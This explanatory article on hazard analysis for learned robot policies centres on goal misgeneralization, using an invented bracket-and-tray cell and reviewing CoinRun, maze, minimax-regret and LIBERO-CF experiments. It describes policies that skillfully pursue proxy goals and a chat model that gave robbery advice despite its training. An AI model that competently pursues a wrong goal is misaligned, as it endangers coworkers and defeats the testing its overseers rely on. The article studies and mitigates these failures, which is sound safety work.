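# Hazard analysis for learned robot policies whose objectives may not transfer

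## Background: shared workspaces, learned policies and what counts as a hazard

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies, before a machine goes into use, how it could hurt someone and what to do about it. For industrial robots this was long fairly simple, because an engineer specified every movement of the arm and a fence kept people away from it. Robots now also work at the same benches as people, and some of them run on a learned policy, a controller (usually a neural network) that turns camera images and other observations into robot actions. The policy's behavior comes from examples or rewards instead of a written program. Such a policy can do the right thing throughout training for the wrong reason. In a new layout, or next to a new coworker, it can then skillfully carry out the wrong task while every part of the machine works. The established methods of hazard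 analysis are older than these policies and may not be adequate for them.

### Sharing a bench with a robot

A fenced cell keeps people safe by separating them from the moving robot arm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general machinery standard known as ISO 12100, describes the usual device, an interlocking guard. The dangerous motion cannot run until the gate is shut, and opening the gate during motion triggers a stop command. The guard protects people regardless of what the arm is doing. If the arm puts a part down in the wrong place, the factory gets scrap, but normally nobody gets hurt.

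A collaborative application deliberately removes that separation. Under the current definition, as quoted by the automation equipment supplier IDEC, it includes at least one collaborative task, a part of the robot's sequence when the robot and operator are inside the same safeguarded space. Protection then comes from keeping a minimum distance or limiting how hard any contact can be. Those limits depend on safety functions, which ISO defines as machine functions whose failure can immediately increase the risk.

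ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard for robot applications and cells (ISO 10218-2), does not use the term "collaborative robot", because an arm on its own is neither safe nor unsafe to stand beside. An application includes the robot, its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment, and engineers can validate only the whole application as collaborative. To show how much the payload matters, ISO compares a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. On a natural reading, a learned policy replaces the task program and is therefore part of the application being assessed.

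(One trap in the vocabulary: a "robot cell" need not have a fence. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that any robot application with safeguards for people counts as a cell, and that scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can be those safeguards.)

### From written motions to learned ones

The first industrial robot is an example of programmed motion. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* traces it to a patent that the American engineer George Devol filed in 1954, for an arm that stored step-by-step commands and could handle parts of up to 500 pounds. Someone enters a position and the arm goes there. If the tray it delivers to is moved and the program stays the same, the robot will drop the part where the tray used to be. The position is stored in the program as a number, and the technician who moves the tray knows to change it.

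Nobody enters the position in a learned policy. There are two common ways to get one.

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, which scores what the robot does in each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time, so the algorithm, rather than the designers, determines how the robot moves.

In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions match theirs. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Written as an average over $N$ demonstrations, it is

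$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(u_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t},\, w_i)$$

Here $i$ numbers the demonstrations, each with a written instruction $w_i$. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the demonstrator's action $u_{i,t}$ at time $t$, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed so far, $h_{i,t}$. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrated actions, and it depends only on those probabilities. Two policies that assign the same probabilities to those actions therefore get the same loss, even if they rely on different features of the image.

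A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Older robots split the work into modules for perception, planning and control, so an engineer could in principle check where the perception module had located a tray. A VLA does all three in one network. Developers typically start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot demonstrations. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, according to Li and colleagues. Even a collection this large contains rather little information about a particular factory's workbench.

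Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it encounters in use, such as different lighting, a rearranged bench or a coworker with different habits. Li and colleagues treat robustness to shift as a matter of safety as well as performance for VLAs, partly because one early error can carry through a long sequence of actions. Under a shift, the policy may still work well, or it may lose skill and drop things. It may also stay skillful but act as if it had a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

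### The bracket and the tray

An invented example makes the problem concrete. The cell, the people and the numbers are all made up.

A robot arm with 20 kg of moving mass works across a shared bench from an assembly worker. Its task is to place a sharp-edged 2 kg metal bracket in a tray. The designers trained its policy on demonstrations in which the tray was always beside a fixture, a clamp that holds the rest of the assembly, and the worker always kept both hands back as the arm approached.

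The policy was meant to put the bracket in the tray, but it learned to deliver it to the spot beside the fixture. Let $f$ be the position of the fixture, $p$ the position of the tray and $d$ the fixed offset between them. In all the training data $p = f + d$, so a policy that goes to $p$ makes the same movements and has the same loss as one that goes to $f + d$. An acceptance test on the same bench cannot distinguish them either.

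Some months later, someone moves the tray 40 cm along the bench to make room. A new coworker has a habit of resting a hand where the tray used to be. The arm picks up the next bracket cleanly, moves along a smooth path and lowers the bracket onto the coworker's hand.

The motors, sensors and gripper all worked, and the network was the same one that passed the acceptance test. Moving the tray or bringing in a new coworker would probably not have caused an injury on its own. If only the tray had moved, a bracket would have landed on the bare bench, which is just a nuisance. If only the coworker had changed, the tray would still have filled the spot where the hand would go.

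A programmed arm would also have gone to the old spot, but everyone around it would have known to expect that, because a programmed arm goes to a stored position. The people who moved this tray had watched a robot with a camera find it every time, and they reasonably assumed that the camera was locating the tray.

### The risk assessment loop

The more specific machinery standards, including those for robots, take their basic terms from ISO 12100. It defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", so a ruined bracket does not count as harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Intended use is use according to the machine's instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour".

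The last two terms both describe what people do with a machine. Resting a hand on the bench falls under one or the other, depending on whether the instructions forbid it. Neither term covers the arm's delivery to the wrong spot, because that is something the machine does.

The standard sets out five steps for the designer to follow in order: determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. The 2010 edition is in force, but ISO has been revising it, and Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) records that a third draft went to ballot in July 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the same five steps and explains what each involves, so it is a good guide to applying them to the bracket cell.

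Limits cover who will use the machine and with what training, how far it moves, how long it should last and what materials it handles. The draft adds limits on the use of artificial intelligence and gives the type of training data as an example. For the bracket cell, a useful entry would be "tray beside the fixture in all demonstrations". Anyone who then moves the tray takes the machine outside its limits, which is a reason to redo the assessment. But to write that entry, somebody first has to notice that the tray never moved, which is difficult because people are bad at noticing what stays the same.

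To identify hazards, the designer goes through the tasks people perform around the machine (such as setting up, teaching, clearing jams and cleaning), the ways they might behave unexpectedly, and the states the machine can be in. In the ISO draft, the machine either performs its intended function or malfunctions, and the listed reasons for malfunction include failed components, design errors and "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence. The bracket arm is not performing its intended function, since the bracket misses the tray, but no component has failed and the policy stopped changing when training ended. "Design error" is probably the closest entry, though it gives an analyst little idea of what to look for.

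Risk estimation starts with the severity of the harm, which here is a cut or crushed fingers. Probability then depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether the person could avoid or limit the harm. Exposure is high because the coworker stands at the bench all shift. The likelihood of a hazardous event is the hardest to estimate. The draft refers designers to reliability data and accident history, but reliability data for motors and brakes don't show where the policy will put a bracket, and a new cell has no accident history. ISO does warn that an absence of accidents is not a reason to presume low risk.

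Evaluation means deciding whether the risk is low enough. If it is not, the designer has to reduce it in a fixed order of preference. Design changes come first, such as grinding the sharp edge off a bracket or using a lighter arm, because only they can remove a hazard outright. A blunt bracket is less dangerous wherever the policy delivers it. Guards and protective devices come next. Warnings and instructions come last, for whatever risk remains, because an instruction such as keeping hands off the bench helps only while people follow it. After each measure, the designer checks whether the risk is now acceptable and whether the measure has introduced a new hazard, and repeats the process if necessary.

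### Two meanings of "hazard"

In machinery standards, a hazard is a "potential source of harm". That is ISO's whole definition, and the recent drafts leave it alone.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a younger method of hazard analysis with a different definition of a hazard. It assumes that accidents can result from interactions between components even when none of them has failed. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a rental car company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the whole ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars. Movement with the engine off is a decent sign of theft on a road, but it is useless as a sign on a ferry.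 This case closely resembles the bracket policy, except that a person had written down the anti-theft rule and could have reread it.

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss when it occurs "together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, so ruined parts or a stopped line can count alongside injury. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent. Being in flight could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, but aircraft are meant to fly, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard.

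The two definitions classify the bracket cell differently, even in an ordinary cycle with the tray in its old place and the coworker's hands back. Under ISO's definition, the moving arm and its sharp-edged load are a hazard in every cycle because they are a potential source of harm, whereas under the STPA definition there is no hazard in the ordinary cycle, because carrying brackets to the tray is the cell's job.

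Suppose the tray has been moved 40 cm and the room is empty. The arm sets a bracket down on bare bench. ISO's list of hazards doesn't change, because the arm and the edge are the same. In STPA, this cycle contains a hazard even though nobody is in the room, because the designers want to prevent that state and in the worst case a hand would be there. Following the handbook's pattern of system, unsafe condition and link to a loss, an analyst might write: "Robot cell lowers a bracket outside the tray [injury to a person]."

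In an ISO 12100 assessment, the policy's mistake belongs mainly under probability, as one possible cause of a hazardous event, whereas in STPA the result of the mistake is itself listed as a hazard. This is to some extent an advantage of STPA, because a team can complete an ISO-style list (moving arm, sharp edge, pinch points) without considering the tray. But Leveson and Thomas also insist that a hazard be stated without its causes, which the analyst looks for in later steps. A team can therefore write the sentence about the bracket and the tray without knowing that the policy follows the fixture, and the ISO definition would not reveal this either.

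### What a method has to do

Three questions follow for any method that might cover this case, including the contact and distance limits in the collaborative robot standards, STPA, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each of a machine's parts and functions could fail.

The method needs a place for the entry "the arm skillfully delivers to the wrong spot because, in training, the tray always stood beside the fixture", without requiring the analyst to record it as a broken part.

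Finding a hazard is a much harder test of a method than recording one after an accident, when almost any form has a box where it can be described. A method passes if a competent team that does not know the answer would, just by following the steps, ask where the bracket goes if somebody moves the tray.

Showing that the hazard is under control requires either evidence that holds for layouts and coworkers absent from the demonstrations or a safeguard that works wherever the arm goes. A thousand incident-free deliveries to a tray beside the fixture would not be enough, because a policy that follows the fixture rather than the tray would also complete them all.

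## When a policy keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined this kind of failure and ran the first experiments on it. They used video games, where levels are easy to rearrange and a failure can't injure anyone.

Their definition starts with an agent (a policy acting in an environment) that has learned by reinforcement to collect a reward $R$, which expresses the intended goal. The environment then changes in some way. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now collects little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", $R'$, which expresses the proxy goal. The word "appears" makes the definition behavioral, so the network doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

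Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this failure. First, training must be varied enough for the skill to work in a new setting, since otherwise the policy tends to memorize action sequences that fail there. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new setting. The bracket cell can easily meet both conditions. The demonstrations might show brackets lying at every angle, which teaches a robust grasp, while the tray never moves. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee the failure, because the policy could still learn to follow the tray. Langosco and colleagues expect the policy to pursue the proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because it relies on a simpler feature. A big clamp bolted to the bench may well be a simpler feature than a shallow tray.

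The bracket policy learned from demonstrations and never received a reward, but the concept of goal misgeneralization can still apply to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines the failure for learning algorithms in general. The team's accompanying post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, describes a language model that learned a task from a few worked examples in its prompt and then asked the user redundant questions.

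The original definition, from Langosco and colleagues, sets no threshold for how low the reward has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which concerns AI catastrophes more generally, proposes comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, and calls any result below that baseline detrimental. The baseline is also useful at a workbench, where a reward that counts brackets in the tray is zero whether a bracket ends up on the bare bench or on the worker's hand. Compared with having no robot, the first outcome leaves her about as well off and the second leaves her much worse off.

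### Four faults that look similar

Suppose a supervisor finds a bracket lying outside the tray. Several quite different faults could have put it there.

The camera might be at fault. If someone has knocked its mount, the whole image shifts and the arm sets every bracket down 10 cm to the left of the tray. Remounting the camera fixes this, but returning the tray to its old place does not. With the fixture-following policy, however, every component passes inspection, and returning the tray to its old place fixes the problem.

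The policy might have lost its skill, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalization. For example, glare from new ceiling lights on the metal might make the arm close its gripper on air, stop halfway or drop the bracket. This can hurt someone too, but nobody watching would think the robot was doing its job.

The policy might also have mistaken one object for another. For example, a worker leaves a gray box lid on the bench, and the arm puts the bracket in the lid. When the worker removes the lid, the arm puts the bracket in the tray, wherever the tray is.

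This is the least clear of the boundaries. If the tray was the only gray rectangle in the demonstrations, the policy may have learned to deliver to gray rectangles, in which case the lid is a valid target. Langosco and colleagues produced a similar case by training a simulated mouse to run through mazes to a yellow diagonal line. In new mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (over 102 runs). They count this as goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the mouse to collect lines. The training reward was equally consistent with collecting yellow things.

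Finally, the reward might have been wrong. Suppose the designers had used reinforcement learning and rewarded the policy for every bracket that came to rest within 5 cm of a point beside the fixture. After the tray moves, a bracket at the old spot still earns full reward, so the fault is in the reward the designers wrote. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization, in which the policy scores badly on its reward. A policy with a misspecified reward misbehaves while scoring well. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction, and their main point is that a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the specification is correct.

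Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from a badly specified reward when nobody knows what the reward would have been. The team's post discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that was trained to be helpful and harmless but would still give advice on robbing a grocery store. Its reward came from human raters who were told to put helpfulness first, and the model's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed about such answers. The post suggests asking how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. For the bracket cell, the equivalent question is what the demonstrators would have done if the tray had moved. They would surely have followed it, so the case counts as goal misgeneralization. In a real cell, the designers can specify the goal imperfectly and the policy can then generalize badly as well, a combination that *Superintelligent Agents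 Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes for AI systems generally.

### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Their agents normally trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, with only the screen's pixels as input. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level but generally went straight past the coin.

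The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in a few of the levels. Random placement in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. This is encouraging for anyone who can occasionally move a tray during data collection. It also shows that the agents had needed variation in the coin's position specifically, since the 100,000 levels already varied in almost everything else.

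In a maze experiment, a mouse trained with its cheese always in the upper right corner still ran to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, using region sizes from 1 to 16. The mouse generalized better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Moving the tray a few centimeters between demonstrations might similarly teach a policy that the bracket belongs somewhere near the fixture.

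In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy, collecting keys, was a step toward the goal of opening chests. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opened chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of the keys were useless.

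These experiments don't show how often the failure occurs, because the researchers built the games to produce it. The post acknowledges this about its own examples. In one, the team wanted an agent to adopt collecting shields against monsters as its goal, but it learned to run away from the monsters instead, so the team had to make them faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. A language model that summarized news sometimes invented facts when given essays, but the team judged that it was behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a goal. Two of the team's examples, including InstructGPT, showed the failure without any such adjustments.

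### When the exceptions are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation of why training can produce a policy that fails on some of the training data. The paper calls each possible arrangement of the environment a level. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls more than a set amount $C$ short of the best possible score on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the intended goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, and scale the total reward per episode to lie between 0 and 1.

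A proxy policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, and on the others it can lose at most 1. Its average score in training therefore satisfies

$$V_{\text{train}}(\text{proxy}) \;\ge\; V_{\text{train}}(\text{best}) - \alpha$$

In practice, training stops within some $\varepsilon$ of the best score. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could return a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In deployment, that policy can fall short of the best score by more than $\beta C$.

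Suppose each episode in the bracket cell earns 1 if the bracket lands in the tray and 0 otherwise, and the tray has moved in 1% of training episodes. We can compare three policies, one of which aims for the tray but fumbles 2% of its grasps.

| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward once the tray has moved for good | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tray, never fumbles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
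| Follows the tray, fumbles 2% of grasps | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Follows the fixture, never fumbles | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |

The fixture policy's average reward is one point below perfect and higher than that of the slightly clumsy policy with the right goal. A team that picks its final network by average reward would choose the fixture policy, even though it is the dangerous one.

If $\alpha$ is zero, average reward cannot distinguish the goals at all. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If a training procedure could return any policy that is optimal in such an environment, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Their definition of goal misgeneralization is stricter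 than Langosco's because it requires the policy to be optimal for the proxy in the new situations. Probably no physical robot meets that standard. The relevant standard for a hazard analysis is whether the policy is good enough to arrive smoothly.

Both proofs show only that the bad outcome is possible. The goal that a real training run produces depends on the network, the algorithm and the order of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Shape generally influenced the choice more than color did, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so there seems to be no simple rule about which feature matters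 more. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Developers of vision-language-action models train in stages too, and a habit from an earlier stage could plausibly persist in the same way, though small maze networks are weak evidence about those models.

### Training against the worst layout

The last column of the table points to a remedy. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a level $\theta$ and the score that policy $\pi$ gets there:

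$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret and feeds them back into training. As long as the policy follows the fixture, the adversary can raise regret by moving the tray, so the rare 1% becomes a large part of the training data.

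Regret works better here than plain worst-case reward. If the tray is out of the arm's reach, every policy scores zero, so an adversary that minimizes reward could keep choosing such layouts, even though the policy can't learn anything from them. An adversary that maximizes regret avoids these layouts because their regret is also zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score in deployment, however common the distinguishing levels are there. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see the whole layout could in principle act optimally in every layout. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and its regret in deployment cannot exceed that, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix.

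The guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce the deployment layouts and that the reward is correct even in unusual ones. It also assumes that the policy observes the full layout and that the adversary finds the worst case, and it weakens gradually if either of these two assumptions fails. For the bracket cell, the simulator must allow the tray and the hand to be anywhere, and the reward must penalize hitting the hand. If the engineer fixed the tray beside the clamp in the simulator because it had always been there, the adversary can't move it, and the theorem offers no protection when the tray is somewhere else in deployment. So someone still has to notice, when building the simulator, that the tray has always been in the same place.

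The experiments used three maze games, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of training, plus runs at 0% and 100%. Under ordinary training on a fixed mix, policies needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalize correctly in two of the games and about 1% in the third. So the 2% from CoinRun does not apply even to other simple games, and a robotics team has no particular percentage to aim for.

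The adversarial methods did better than ordinary training. In a game where the cheese usually sat in the corner, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed. The strongest method could edit levels as well as replay them, and it received exact regret values from a program that solved each maze. It generalized correctly in all three games at every nonzero share tested. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create some.

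Nobody has a program that computes the best possible performance on a factory bench, so regret there can't be calculated exactly. When the same method estimated regret from the best score it had seen on a level, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests game. Good scores were so hard to reach by chance in the distinguishing levels that the estimates there were misleading.

A language model might help identify goals that training fails to distinguish. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the corner-cheese maze and sample runs, and asked how the training could fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, its answers identified the cheese and its location as indistinguishable, though the maze experiment was already public and the model may have seen it in training. They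 then had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs in mazes with randomly placed cheese, turned its preferences into a new reward and resumed training. Generalization improved for seven of the ten reported region sizes, but not for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner of the training mazes and the two goals coincided completely.

### Memorized movements and rival proxies

A skeptic could say that the bracket arm has no goal at all and merely repeats a movement. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for this, which compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the policy took:

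$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The definition compares two probabilities for a policy's path. The first is the path's probability if an agent pursuing some reward $R$ produced it, averaged over many candidate rewards with weights $\eta(R)$. The second is its probability if a "device" produced it, where a device is a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average, the agent explanation fits its paths better.

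They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted paths. One set of paths went straight to the goal's old position from random starting points, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. Another set imitated a memorized route by wandering at random until they crossed it, then following it to the end, and the method gave these a probability of 0.07. On this account, a memorized destination counts as a goal if the policy can reach it from many starting points, but a memorized route does not. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so nobody can run it on a real arm. However, a tester can easily do a rough version by starting the arm from the other side of the bench, or putting a box in its way, and checking whether the bracket still ends up beside the fixture.

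The hazard belongs in the analysis even if the policy's behavior turns out to be too simple to count as pursuing a goal. An arm that only replays one route can lower a bracket onto a hand as smoothly as one that pursues the wrong goal, provided that it starts from its usual position.

Evaluators can tell two proxies apart from behavior if they can build a situation where the proxies lead to different actions. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which rules out the wall as its target.

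The same experiment is a reason for caution about looking for a single goal inside the network, because two parts of the network had learned different proxies. One part is the policy. The other, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and these estimates guide the policy's learning during training. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the policy kept running past it.

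The policy's behavior on the bench is consistent with the goal "beside the fixture," with "60 cm from the left edge," and probably with several others that nobody has thought of. Moving the fixture but not the tray distinguishes the first two. Each further candidate goal needs its own arrangement, and observing behavior can rule out only the goals that someone has proposed.

### Is it just generalization error?

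The bracket policy fitted its training data and gives wrong outputs on new data. Machine learning researchers have long called this generalization error, and one can argue that calling it a wrong "goal" only adds an interpretation after the fact. Work on remedies gives this objection some support. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction between capability and goal as a sensible description of behavior but does not build on it. Its agents plan by proposing targets for themselves and estimating which ones they can reach. According to the paper's analysis, better estimates reduce failures of both capability and goal, because judging a target takes skill and agents that judge better choose bad targets less often.

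*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) replies that some remedies improve a policy's skill without correcting its goal. For example, a policy might plan using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of what is rewarding. Improving the first model makes the policy less clumsy, but if the second is biased, it also makes the policy pursue the wrong goal more effectively. In the bracket cell, better obstacle avoidance would let the arm steer around a toolbox that might otherwise have stopped it short of the coworker's hand.

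For a bolted-down arm, the most important difference in consequences is that a wrong goal gives workers less warning than a loss of skill. An arm that has lost its skill often hesitates, misses grasps and drops parts, so a worker can see that something is wrong and step back. The fixture-following arm keeps a firm grip and a smooth path until the moment of contact, so a monitor that watches for jerky motion or failed grasps would not detect the problem. Langosco and colleagues focus on severity, arguing that incompetence risks only accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. That overstates the contrast here, because a bolted-down arm can reach only what is on the bench, and a clumsy one can still break a worker's toe by dropping a 2 kg bracket.

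Describing behavior in terms of goals also yields predictions. Brown and Young modeled each agent's preferences by giving every object a single score per agent, and fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairings. In 89.7% of the remaining pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required consistent choices between objects. An analyst who suspects that a policy follows the fixture can predict where the next bracket will land and which part of the bench to keep hands away from, which is not possible knowing only that the policy may generalize badly.

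## What robot policies do in new layouts and with new coworkers

Researchers have in effect repeated the CoinRun experiment on vision-language-action models by moving objects or changing instructions and recording what the robot arm does. Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in which the arm follows a written instruction to handle groceries, bowls or bottles. Several policies complete well over 90% of the tasks after developers fine-tune them (train them further) on LIBERO's demonstrations.

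In LIBERO, objects hardly move between training and testing, because the benchmark places them within regions only 2 to 5 cm wide (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026, *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*). A high score therefore shows that a policy is skillful, but not which goal it has.

### Familiar scenes with new instructions

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept LIBERO's scenes and changed the instructions. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), has 50 tasks that are feasible in a familiar scene but that the policy was rarely or never trained on there. Some tasks involve an object that was only background in training, some involve an object missing from the fine-tuning data, and some require a sequence of several steps. Each policy attempted each task 50 times.

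Benchmarks normally record only whether the robot did what it was told, which Fang and colleagues call faithful success. They also counted biased success, where the robot completes the task shown in that scene's demonstrations. The averages over the four groups of tasks were as follows.

| Policy | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|---|
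| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open model with 7 billion parameters, followed the new instruction in only 0.4% of trials. In most trials it carried out its old task instead. A reader who saw only the conventional success score could conclude that the robot had stopped working. π0.5, a newer policy from the company Physical Intelligence, followed instructions more often but still completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one. It completed neither task in at least a quarter of its trials, so some of its failures were due to loss of skill.

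There was one clear exception. On the multi-step tasks, X-VLA completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the old one in 9.1%.

Fang and colleagues explain the general pattern with Bayes' rule. For an action $a$, an observation $o$ and an instruction $l$,

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(l \mid a, o)$$

The first factor on the right is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If every demonstration in a scene showed the same task, the first factor strongly favors that task, and the second has to favor a different task very strongly to outweigh it. The formula is a way of thinking about the policies, not a description of how they work internally, but it predicts that they should be able to do the tasks they were trained on without any instruction.

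When Fang and colleagues deleted the instruction on the original LIBERO tasks, two of the three policies still succeeded more than half the time. Success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. All three scored about 10% or less on the one group of tasks that share a single scene, where the image doesn't show which task to do. Deleting the instruction would therefore be a poor way to stop a workplace robot arm from doing its old job.

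Another test removed the old task's object from the scene while keeping the new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the right object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%. The old object had evidently been drawing the arm away from tasks that the policies could sometimes perform. There were other problems too, since 60% of trials still failed without it.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, found much the same. It changed instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in view. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arms still tended to reach for the original target.

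### Strengthening the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, needs no change to the policy itself. At each step, the system computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary instructed action. The experiments used 1.5 for π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more on the scene. Higher values made the arm follow instructions more often but handle objects less accurately. The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction deleted, or from a second policy trained on images alone.

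The second policy did better. The remedy raised π0.5's success on the instructed tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, so it reduced the wrong behavior more than it increased the right one. That still helps safety if the arm mostly fails to finish any task, though a fumbling arm can hurt people too. The remedy also increased the time needed to compute each batch of actions from 80 to about 133 milliseconds.

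They then tried π0.5 on a physical arm. In most scenes they gave the policy 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration each of two others, to imitate a workplace where one job dominates. They ran 10 trials of each instruction.

One scene had three identical cups, with the middle one as the main target in training. When told to pick up the left cup, the arm went for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials. When told to pick up the right cup, it went for the middle one in 7 trials. It lifted the middle cup every time it went for it. The trials were few, but they clearly show a robot skillfully doing the wrong task. The arm made far fewer mistakes with soft drink cans, going for the correct can in all the Sprite trials and 9 of the 10 Fanta trials.

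Another scene is more worrying for anyone who works next to a robot. The main task was to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the arm went on to place the banana in 8 of 10 trials. A worker who thought the job was done and reached for the tray after the apple landed could be in the arm's path when it returned.

With guidance, the arm went for the unwanted banana less often, in 3 of 10 trials. Guidance helped less with the cups. The arm still went for the middle cup in 7 of 10 trials when told to choose the left one, and in 5 of 10 when told to choose the right one.

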